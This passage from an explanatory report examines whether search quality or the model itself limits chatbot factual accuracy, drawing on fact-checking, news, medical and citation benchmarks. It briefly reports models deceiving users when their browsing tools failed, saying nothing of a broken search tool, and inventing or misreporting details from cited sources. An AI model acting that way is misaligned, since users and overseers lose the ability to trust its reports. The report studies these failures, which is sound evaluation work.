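With the larger agent, however, the trained ranking model slightly outscored the oracle on one dataset, 0.587 to 0.584. The oracle picks passages by matching the answer's words, which is a crude method. If the question is whether two films come from the same country, the answer is "yes" or "no", and neither word helps to identify a passage about the films.

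### Fact-checking with the verdict supplied

The most quoted result in favour of giving models better evidence comes from political fact-checking. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce its ratings for more than 6,000 claims. The models could also reply that they didn't have enough information.

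The study's main measure is macro F1. For each rating, precision is the share of the claims given that rating by the model that deserved it, and recall is the share of the claims deserving it that the model caught. (This is a different measure from evidence recall.) F1 combines the two so that a model needs both to score well:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

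In one test, the search version of GPT-4o never gave the rating "Pants on Fire" wrongly (a precision of 1.00) but missed about a third of the claims that deserved it (a recall of 0.64), so its F1 for that rating was 0.78. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, so rare ratings count as much as common ones. Random guessing would get a macro F1 of about 0.16 on these claims.

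For the main part of the study, the researchers built a searchable database of about 24,000 PolitiFact article summaries written by GPT-3.5. The table gives macro F1 for some of the models, with and without the six summaries that best matched each claim.

| Model | Memory only | Web search | Summaries | Web search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
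| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| o3-mini | 0.27 | not tested | 0.90 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 | not tested |

Reasoning made little difference. Three of the four reasoning models beat comparable standard models, by 0.06 on average, and the fourth did slightly worse.

Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but did not help Google's, although both had access to the web, where PolitiFact's articles were available. In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o's search version linked to the PolitiFact article that rated the claim. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of 6,137 answers, which suggests that it made little use of search.

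Almost every model did well when given summaries. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a plain-language account of the study, reports a best score of 0.90, up from 0.27 without summaries. Those figures match o3-mini's scores in the paper, but the paper's highest score is 0.92, for GPT-4o with both summaries and web search. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it.

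The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because the summaries contained the correct answers. Each ended with PolitiFact's verdict on the claim it covered, and those verdicts were also the standard for marking the models. For 98% of claims, the six retrieved summaries included the matching one. A model could therefore score well without weighing any evidence, by recognising which summary was about the claim and copying its rating.

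A simple program that did this without error would have been right about 98% of the time. GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, even with nine summaries. Its errors were mostly failures to give the right rating to claims that deserved one (a recall of 0.85), rather than wrong ratings (a precision of 0.97), and some of those failures were probably abstentions. The smallest Llama model scored only 0.38 even when it was given the verdict, so supplying the answer isn't enough for every model.

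The study shows that when a professional fact-check exists, a system that reliably retrieves it will be far more accurate than one that relies on memory, and that ordinary web search often fails to retrieve it. The study doesn't show whether the same models could judge a claim from speeches, budgets and statistics. Researchers could test this by supplying the sources that PolitiFact's journalists used, without the verdict or the article's conclusions.

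### Why oracle tests overstate what better search can achieve

In the BrowseComp-Plus oracle test, GPT-4.1 never had to rule out musicians who fit three of the clues but not the fourth. Such distractors lower accuracy less when the model can easily recognise them. DeVerna and colleagues found that most models did about as well with nine summaries as with three, presumably because a summary about a different claim is easy to ignore. Web results may be harder to ignore. GPT-4o mini scored 0.89 with summaries alone, while its search version scored 0.81 with the same summaries and web access.

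Choosing the right documents also answers much of the question. Chen and colleagues found the evidence by giving o3 the answers in advance. Given six pages that all concern Otto Knows, a model only has to confirm that the clues fit. A search engine given only the question would, in effect, have to solve it to collect those pages. The 93.49% is therefore a good measure of how well GPT-4.1 reads evidence, but a poor forecast of what it would score with a better search engine.

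The oracle test also gave GPT-4.1 whole documents, whereas its searches showed it only the first 512 tokens of each result. Giving it a tool to open whole documents while searching raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%. So about 8 of the 58 points came from seeing whole documents, not from finding better ones.

Oracle tests also assume that the evidence exists and that a system can access it. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions because the researchers dropped 436 of the original 1,266. For 124 of the dropped questions, o3 returned no usable evidence. For another 137, the researchers couldn't copy at least one of the pages. They dropped most of the rest because annotators couldn't find enough support, even though the annotators knew the answer and were told to search for at least 20 minutes before giving up.

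If GPT-4.1 got every dropped question wrong, its accuracy with perfect retrieval would be about 61% on the original set, compared with 93% on the questions that were kept. A live system could answer some of the dropped questions, though, since a few failed only because o3 formatted its output badly.

A fixed collection makes searching easier even without an oracle. DR Tulu found the right paper for 42.0% of the SAGE questions with web search and for 75.8% with BM25 on the fixed collection, which was certain to contain it. Chen and colleagues made their collection almost 100 times as large by adding millions of other web pages. Qwen3-32B's accuracy then fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the embedding-based retriever but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25, possibly because a larger collection gives a better estimate of which words are rare.

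The fact-checking study is even more limited in this way, because PolitiFact had already published an article about every claim in it. DeVerna and colleagues warn that models may do worse on breaking news, where the facts are incomplete or still changing.

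## Why do chatbots with web search get current news wrong?

News is hard for chatbots because the facts are newer than their training data, so they have to find them. Suzgun and colleagues tested how well six commercial chatbots do this. Each day from February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected the top fifteen stories from each of six BBC News services and had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 questions per service, for a total of 2,100. The services publish in English (for the US and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question was in the language of its story and had five possible answers. One question was what had cut short NASA's first launch rehearsal for the Artemis II mission (a hydrogen leak). The chatbots answered on the same day, using their own web search.

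| Model | Accuracy, all languages | Accuracy, Hindi | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | 6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | 43% |

These scores are high. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test based on weekly news quizzes, the best systems got about 60% in 2022 and a little over 80% in 2024. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, which may have given it an advantage. The researchers estimate that advantage at no more than about one point, but the model's lead over Grok 4 is smaller than that.

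Multiple choice also makes the task easier. On April 6, the researchers asked a new set of questions with and without options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 71% without, and the models ranked in the same order either way. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, whose Hindi and French results were missing, to 22 points for GPT-4o mini. Some of the additional errors were probably not false answers, because the graders also marked replies such as "I could not find" as incorrect.

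The chatbots scored 31 to 46 percentage points lower on the US and Canada questions with search switched off. Grok 4 fell from 97% to 51%, and GPT-5 from 89% to about 58%. So GPT-5 did better than Grok 4 from memory but worse with search. Its low place in the table is more likely to come from what its searches returned, or what it did with the results, than from knowing less.

### What went wrong in 1,497 answers

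The chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers in the main test. Three AI models sorted these into eight types.

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| The search found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The model had the right information but gave its answer in a faulty form | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
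| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| The model misread a correct source | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8% |
| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The two most common types of error make up 71.5% of the total, so Suzgun and colleagues consider retrieval the main bottleneck. The chatbots rarely misread a correct source, with only 49 cases in 12,600 answers.

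When the search finds a related source with different details, the model can answer faithfully and still be marked wrong. One Hindi question asked what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but GPT-5 answered 10% and cited Sagar Sandesh, an Indian site. Other maritime sources give 10–12%, so a model that repeated what it found wouldn't match the BBC's figure. The answer may not have been false, since the question named neither a source nor a year and published estimates differ.

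In another case, the chatbot's answer was probably more accurate than the answer key. The BBC had written that the television series *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok 4 looked up the figures for all six seasons on Wikipedia, calculated an average of 4.95 million and chose "five million", which was marked wrong. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reference answers are rounded like this. Their error rate therefore measures how often a chatbot disagrees with a particular article, which usually but not always means the chatbot is wrong.

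The retrieval categories also seem to include mistakes made after a successful search. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had to give the per-episode budget of the Canadian series *Heated Rivalry*. The BBC put it at less than 5 million Canadian dollars, as did two of the sources Claude found. Claude instead relied on a third source, which gave "$3.6 million", apparently the same sum in US dollars, and chose "C$3.6m". The paper lists this among eleven examples of "retrieval and grounding failures". In at least two of the others, about American tariff revenue and a land grant in Florida, the chatbot also found the right figure but chose a different one. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate types of failure, so they don't show how common the problem is.

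Suzgun and colleagues concede that even when retrieval failed, the model may have caused the failure, because it writes the search queries. They had no access to the companies' search systems, so when a search found nothing useful, they couldn't tell whether the query was poor, the index lacked the page or the search system ranked the page too low.

No human checked the labels, and one of the AI judges, Gemini 3 Pro, was also one of the chatbots under test. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 made nearly two-thirds of the errors, so the totals depend heavily on those two models. The pattern can differ for a stronger model. Gemini 3 Pro overrode the evidence it had retrieved in 21.2% of its errors, compared with 6–10% for the other models.

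The study didn't include an oracle test, but its error counts allow a rough estimate of how much retrieval matters. About 1,070 errors (8.5% of all answers) were labeled as retrieval errors, and about 430 (3.4%) were given other labels. If the labels are right, perfect retrieval would raise average accuracy by roughly 8 points, and perfect use of the evidence would raise it by about 3. The two gains would be equal if, in about 30% of the errors labeled as retrieval errors, the model actually had the right figure and rejected it, as it did with *Heated Rivalry*. The study's conclusion is therefore plausible for well-formed questions, but it depends on labels that nobody has checked against human judgment.

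### Citations and the gap in Hindi

Chatbots that cited sources more often weren't noticeably more accurate. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers and came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 84.7% and came third.

The chatbots also relied on quite different sources. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it, and the two OpenAI models almost never did, perhaps because the BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers. Claude still got 90% of the questions right, so most of the facts must have been available elsewhere or possible to infer.

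Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% in the other five languages. Accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within about 2.5 points of accuracy in English, so the chatbots don't have a general problem with languages other than English.

The results without search suggest that the gap between English and Hindi arises during the search. With search off, the chatbots got nearly 60% of the Hindi questions right, about as many as in English. Search added 31 points to GPT-5's accuracy in English but only 15 in Hindi. If the main problem were understanding Hindi, the chatbots would presumably have done worse in Hindi without search too.

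Suzgun and colleagues think that a Hindi question often leads a chatbot to English pages on the same topic, which give different details. English Wikipedia was the most cited site in answers to Hindi questions, with 3.1% of the citations, while the most cited Hindi-language outlet, Aaj Tak, had 2.2%. Across all six languages, nine of the ten most cited sites were mainly in English. These figures offer some support for the explanation, but 3.1% is a small share, and a citation doesn't show that the page caused an error. The counts are also of little use for understanding the two Gemini models, which had the highest accuracy in Hindi, because their citations are redirect links that the researchers couldn't automatically trace to the original sites.

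Other factors explain part of the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and the chatbots did worse on those topics in every language. But Hindi accuracy was still lower when the researchers compared education stories alone. The researchers also sent all their queries from servers in the United States, and search engines adapt results to the user's location. Someone asking the same question in India might get more Hindi pages and better answers.

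The reliance on English pages could have several causes. Most coverage of some events may be in English, or search engines may rank English pages too high. The model may also write queries that favour English pages, perhaps because it was trained on so much English text. Better indexing of Hindi news would help if the index covers it poorly, but it wouldn't fix the model's queries.

### Questions with a false premise

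People often misremember the news they are asking about. To test how chatbots respond to such errors, the researchers took four days of US and Canada stories and wrote questions that each contained one altered fact. They added a sixth answer option, such as "insufficient information to answer". One question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name, but it was his father, the civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson, who had died. The right choice was "none of the above", but GPT-5 chose "Jesse Louis Jackson" and cited Wikipedia's page on the son, who is alive.

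Four chatbots took this test, with 100 questions each. On ordinary questions from the same service, they had scored 88–96%.

| Model | Correct answers | False premise noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 did barely better than blind guessing, which would get about 17%. Retrieval may explain some of the fall, because a false detail in the question can end up in the search query. In the Jackson example, GPT-5 found a page about the man the question named. The page was about a living man, which should have been enough to show that something was wrong with the question, but the model didn't compare the premise with the page.

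Claude's results are stronger evidence that the model is at fault. It detected the false premise in 78 of the 100 questions but answered only 46 correctly, so it chose a wrong option for at least 32 questions whose false premise it had detected. A better search engine might have supplied the true facts, but even without them Claude could have avoided a false answer by choosing the option for insufficient information.

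Grok 4 got at least 11 questions right without noticing the false premise. Suzgun and colleagues credit its search, which they say often recovered the true facts. Grok 4 may instead have abstained because none of the other options matched its search results. The paper's abstract equates accuracy in this test with the rate of abstention, so the score alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

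The test was small, covered only English and used questions that Gemini 3 Flash had written to mislead, so its scores are a poor guide to how often an ordinary slip of memory in a question leads to a false answer. But they show that the low rate of reading errors in the main test applies to questions with true premises. A chatbot can be very good at extracting an answer from a page and much worse at noticing that the page contradicts the question.

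### OpenAI's figures with browsing on and off

AI companies test their models' factual accuracy and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives error rates with and without web browsing for prompts from two public benchmarks. LongFact contains requests for detailed answers about concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, and FActScore contains requests for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web.

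The table shows the percentage of claims that were false for o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The figures come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

| Test | GPT-5, browsing on | GPT-5, browsing off | o3, browsing on | o3, browsing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 5.9% |
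| LongFact, objects | 0.8% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| FActScore, biographies | 1.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 24.2% |

Browsing helped both GPT-5 and o3, especially with biographies. But GPT-5 without web access made fewer errors than o3 with it on all three tests, so changing the model mattered more than adding web access on these tests. In the news test, by contrast, even the strongest chatbots did badly without search.

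Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Notable people and general concepts are well documented in training data, and a model writing a long answer can leave out details it isn't sure of. A news question requires one particular recent fact. The system card also includes SimpleQA, a set of questions about specific facts with short answers. Without the web, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of those questions correctly and 40% wrongly, even though only about 1% of its claims on LongFact were false.

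GPT-5 was also far less reliable when it had to cite academic papers from memory. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, an excerpt from a *Nature* article, quotes the AI researcher Akari Asai, who found that GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access. That was half as many errors as GPT-4o made.

SimpleQA results also show that a model can give far fewer false answers without retrieving anything. Two of OpenAI's smaller models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 24% and 22% of the questions correctly. But o4-mini answered 75% wrongly, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half.

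OpenAI also tested its models with browsing on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. According to its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, compared with 22.0% of o3's. gpt-5-thinking made almost as many correct claims per response (7.2 on average, compared with 7.7), so its lower error rate didn't come mainly from saying less. The grader was again an AI model with web access, and human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI gives no figures for these prompts with browsing off, so the results don't show how much of the accuracy comes from search.

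Figures for later models are harder to compare. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites a Mashable report that OpenAI measured hallucination rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. The second figure is nearly four times the 4.5% in the GPT-5 card, so the two evaluations can't have been equivalent. AI Tool Briefing's *GPT-5.3 Instant Review* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.3 Instant hallucinated 26.8% less than its predecessor with web access and 19.7% less without it. If those figures are right, the newer model was better even when both could search, but they don't show how often either was wrong.

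OpenAI's system cards from the summer of 2026 focus on unusually difficult conversations. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of hard prompts. The hallucination sections of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, cover conversations in which users had reported factual errors. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors in these than GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these results compares a model with browsing on and off, so they can't show whether the improvement came from the model's knowledge, its searching or its use of what it found. The FACTS Leaderboard scores memory and search separately, which allows a rough comparison for Anthropic's and Google's models.

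When tests use a broken search tool, retrieval fails for every model, so differences in honesty come from the models themselves. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive in tasks where the browsing tools didn't work, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. A later version of this test gave models a task that would normally need search, but no working search tool. OpenAI found that, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

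## When is the model, rather than retrieval, what limits accuracy?

Better search can't help a model that ignores the page it retrieved. Small language models often do this, even with simple factual questions. Stronger models seldom do, but they still add details that their sources don't contain, and many answer when they should abstain.

### Small models with the answer in front of them

Pandey tested five open models with between 360 million and 8 billion parameters. Models this small are cheap and can run on a phone or laptop, so developers would like to use retrieval to supply missing facts. Each model first answered short factual questions without any passages, and Pandey labeled the questions that model got right as known and the rest as unknown. Four of the models then answered 756 questions with passages from Wikipedia. An embedding-based retriever chose the passages in one condition,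 and in the other, an oracle test, the first passage always contained the answer.

| Parameters | Unknown questions answered, retriever | Unknown questions answered, oracle | Known answers kept, retriever | Known answers kept, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 4.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| 3 billion | 6.2% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| 7 billion | 8.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

The fourth model, with 360 million parameters, got nothing right in either condition.

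Even when the passage contained the answer, Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it couldn't answer without retrieval. Of the questions it could answer without retrieval, it got 41.6% wrong when given a passage containing the answer, and just over half wrong when given passages from the ordinary retriever.

Pandey combines the two effects in one equation. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers. Retrieval lets it answer a share *g* of the questions it didn't know, but spoils a share *l* of the answers it did know. Its accuracy then changes by:

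$$\Delta=(1-k)\,g-k\,l$$

Qwen2.5-7B answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without retrieval. With the retriever, it got 8.0% of the previously missed questions right, but it got 51.2% of the previously correct ones wrong. The new correct answers added 6.5 percentage points to overall accuracy and the new errors removed 9.5, for a net loss of 3.0 points. With the oracle, it gained 11.9 points and lost 7.7, for a net gain of 4.2.

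The more answers a model already knows, the more of them retrieval can make it get wrong. At the rates measured with the retriever, retrieval would raise accuracy only for a model that knew less than 13.5% of the answers. If Qwen2.5-7B could tell which answers it knew and searched only for the others, it would keep the 6.5-point gain without losing any correct answers, but few small models are likely to judge their own knowledge that well.

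By a rough estimate from the same figures, the model's use of evidence limited accuracy more than retrieval did. Perfect retrieval would raise the model's accuracy from 15.5% to 22.7%, a gain of about 7 points. The retriever's top five passages contained the answer for about 22% of these questions. If the model did about as well on those questions as it did in the oracle test, perfect use of the passages would add about 17 points.

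Any added text, even a correct passage, seems to distract small models. For the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, correct passages did not turn significantly fewer correct answers into wrong ones than the retriever's passages did. The instruction to answer from the passage may also make a model set aside what it knows, but relaxing that instruction made little difference. When Pandey told the 3-billion-parameter model to use the text only if it helped, the model scored 12.5%, compared with 12.0% under the original instruction and 19.5% with no text.

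The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Pandey required an exact match with the reference answer, so a full sentence naming Canberra as Australia's capital counted as wrong. Under a looser rule, Qwen2.5-7B's 14.6% rises to about 21%. The strict rule probably also exaggerates how many known answers the passages spoiled, because a model given a passage is more likely to reply in a full sentence. Sorting the questions into known and unknown by a single run exaggerates both losses and gains, because random changes between runs get counted as effects of the passages. The sorting doesn't affect the net figures, which compare total accuracy with and without the passages.

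To run the four models on free hardware, Pandey also compressed them to 4 bits per parameter, which can make a model less accurate. The fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, ran uncompressed, and its accuracy still fell from 24.0% to 17.5% when it received passages from the embedding-based retriever. But Pandey tested it on only 200 questions and left it out of the oracle test, so all the oracle results come from compressed models.

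The collection was also small, about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the retriever often had nothing useful to find. The 3.0-point loss is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of retrieving from all of Wikipedia. The 4.2-point oracle gain is a better estimate of the most this model could gain from better search, at least under strict scoring.

### Small gains on medical questions

Larger models can also gain little from retrieval, though it is harder to say why. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of biomedical questions, some from medical exams and others from patients. It combined four retrieval methods with four collections: 16.2 million abstracts from the research database PubMed, medical textbooks, patients' questions with doctors' replies, and Yahoo Answers. Each model received the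 top five documents.

Retrieval usually changed scores by no more than one or two points. The main measure for open-ended questions was ROUGE-L, which scores an answer from 0 to 100 by how much of its wording appears in the same order in a reference answer. The largest average gain was 1.2 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with PubMed. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval often lowered scores. The same model averaged 82.8% without retrieval, 80.9% with PubMed and 77.3% with the doctors' replies.

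Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the models' weak use of evidence is probably the main bottleneck. But their experiment had no oracle test, and retrieval would also help little if the five documents seldom contained the answer. Results on one set of questions, BioASQ, support this second explanation. Experts base BioASQ questions on PubMed literature, so the PubMed collection is likely to contain the evidence. Retrieval from PubMed raised the BioASQ score of Llama 3.1 8B from 21.7 to 27.4 and that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 21.9 to 29.0. These gains come from only 80 questions, but they suggest that the models can use evidence when they get it.

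The researchers also argue that the choice of model matters far more than the choice of retriever or collection. This is true of the multiple-choice questions, where Llama 3.1 70B scored 86.4% without retrieval and Mistral 7B scored 75.7%. But on the open-ended questions, the five models' average ROUGE-L scores without retrieval were within 1.3 points of each other, about the same as the largest gain from retrieval. ROUGE-L may hide real differences between the models, because correct answers score low when their wording differs from the reference answer.

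Another reason the gains on exam questions were small is that the models already knew most of the answers (*p* in the accuracy formula was already high), so even perfect retrieval could add little. Added text could still distract the larger models. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 82.3% with the doctors' replies but rose slightly, to 86.9%, with PubMed.

### Claims that go beyond the cited source

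A strong model with web search can find the right paper and still describe it wrongly. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this with 950 conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation starts with a question, and another language model then writes two follow-ups based on the answers so far. The researchers told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. To limit costs, they used only 100 of the conversations on each of the first three subjects, but all 200 on programming.

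An automated judge then took up to five claims from each answer, looked for the cited sources and read the relevant parts of their full text. A claim could fail because the reference was wrong, for example if the paper didn't exist, or because the source was real but didn't support the claim. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that OpenAI uses, but said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge. The paper states that the answers should not change over time.

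In programming, where models seldom cite sources, the judge instead looked for packages and functions that don't exist, and failed the whole response if it found one. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed or, for programming, the percentage of responses.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
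| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average failure rate, and nearly all of the improvement came in research and medicine. But with search, Claude did slightly worse at programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases.

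Search engines are good at establishing that a paper exists, but the model still has to describe it correctly. For research papers, Fan and colleagues also reported wrong references and unsupported content separately. With search on, 7.0% of Claude's claims had a wrong reference, down from 38.6%, but 29.5% said something the source didn't support, down from 83.9%. For GPT-5.2, wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and unsupported content from 73.8% to 51.6%. Subtracting the wrong references from all failures leaves the claims that cited a real source but misreported it, which were about 23% of Claude's claims and 46% of GPT-5.2's.

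The pipeline is partly responsible for these errors. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved, so they may have had only a title and an abstract, or a snippet. A tool that opened PDFs would probably prevent some of these errors, but the model could also prevent them by leaving out details it hadn't read. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which may explain much of the difference between the two models, because an encyclopedia page is easier to open and check.

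These rates are far higher than the false-claim rate of roughly 1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on LongFact. However, Fan and colleagues deliberately chose obscure topics, and they measured groundedness rather than truthfulness. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from research papers, it agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of reference judgments but only 87.9% of content judgments. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgments, so some of these cases are hard for people too.

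Chatbots almost never misread a correct source in the news test, but that task was quite different. Choosing one of five options requires a single fact, and the options leave little room to embellish it. A long answer about a research paper contains many specific claims, and the model can invent a detail in any of them. Its mistakes can also carry over into later answers, because the model rereads the whole conversation each time. Depending on the model, 3–20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later.

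### Answering when there is no evidence

If the county never posted its mattress fee, the best a chatbot can do is say that it couldn't find it. Models may be especially likely to guess at real but obscure facts like this one. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models abstained more often for the invented ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure work leaves enough traces in the training data to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves none.

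*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found that searching made models slightly less cautious, even though a failed search is a sign that the answer may not exist. Nine models answered 1,188 questions drawn from existing datasets, with and without a tool that searched Wikipedia. Half of the questions were unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones asked about the future (who won the 2030 World Cup), some had a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), and some left out necessary information (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the American state).

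With search, the average share of answerable questions that the models got right rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The paper reports these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%.) Much of the fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rate for the other eight models fell by only 2.5 points on average, and the rate for Kimi-K2, a much larger model, didn't fall at all. For strong models, the effect of search on abstention matters less than the fact that they answered about half of the unanswerable questions with or without it.

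Some of those answers may be harmless. Most people who ask for the capital of Georgia would be satisfied with "Tbilisi", but the test counts it as a failure unless the model mentions the ambiguity. Models with search abstained on 22% of the questions with missing information, compared with about 60% of the other two kinds.

Models also kept searching when it no longer helped. Xie and colleagues allowed OpenAI's o4-mini between 0 and 19 rounds of search. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven rounds, while it abstained less and less on unanswerable ones. Across the nine models, search also doubled the average resources used per correct response, counting both the text a model processes and the searches it makes.

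The retrieved text seems to influence whether a model abstains. Xie and colleagues sorted the documents that six of the models had found for unanswerable questions. When every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer, the models abstained 89–99% of the time. When every relevant document seemed to support an answer, they abstained only 16–20% of the time. Documents indicating that a question has no answer are rare, because people usually write about what they know. For example, a web page listing how many eggs various animals lay is easier to find than one explaining that tigers don't lay any.

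This comparison doesn't prove that the documents caused the abstention, because questions with such documents may be easier to recognise as unanswerable. To test whether the documents had this effect, the researchers added ten artificial ones to the collection for each question, all indicating that the question couldn't be answered. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the retriever ranked the new documents too low. Changing the model's instructions worked much better. Abstention rose by 10 to 13 points when the researchers told the model that abstaining was acceptable, showed it examples, or had it first consider whether the question was answerable. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than 2 points. So at least some of the failure to abstain came from the model's instructions, and developers could reduce it without changing the retriever.

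Xie and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that compares AI models, gives more recent evidence about guessing. It has 3,000 factual questions and, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, allows no tools, so the models answer from memory. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

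$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{abstentions}}$$

The leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon were 11% and 4%, both at high effort.

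The hallucination rate excludes the questions a model answered correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. The benchmark also reports a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude gave more correct answers than Gemini, but also more than four times as many wrong ones.

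Developers can change this tendency quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, but the benchmark dropped its easiest questions in October, so the higher rate isn't clear evidence that the tendency worsened.

A chatbot with web access can look up many of the facts it doesn't know, so these rates don't predict how often it makes false statements in practice. They matter most when a search finds nothing. A model that often guesses when answering from memory may also be more likely to guess after a failed search, but a test without tools can't confirm this.

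### Have stronger models moved the limit?

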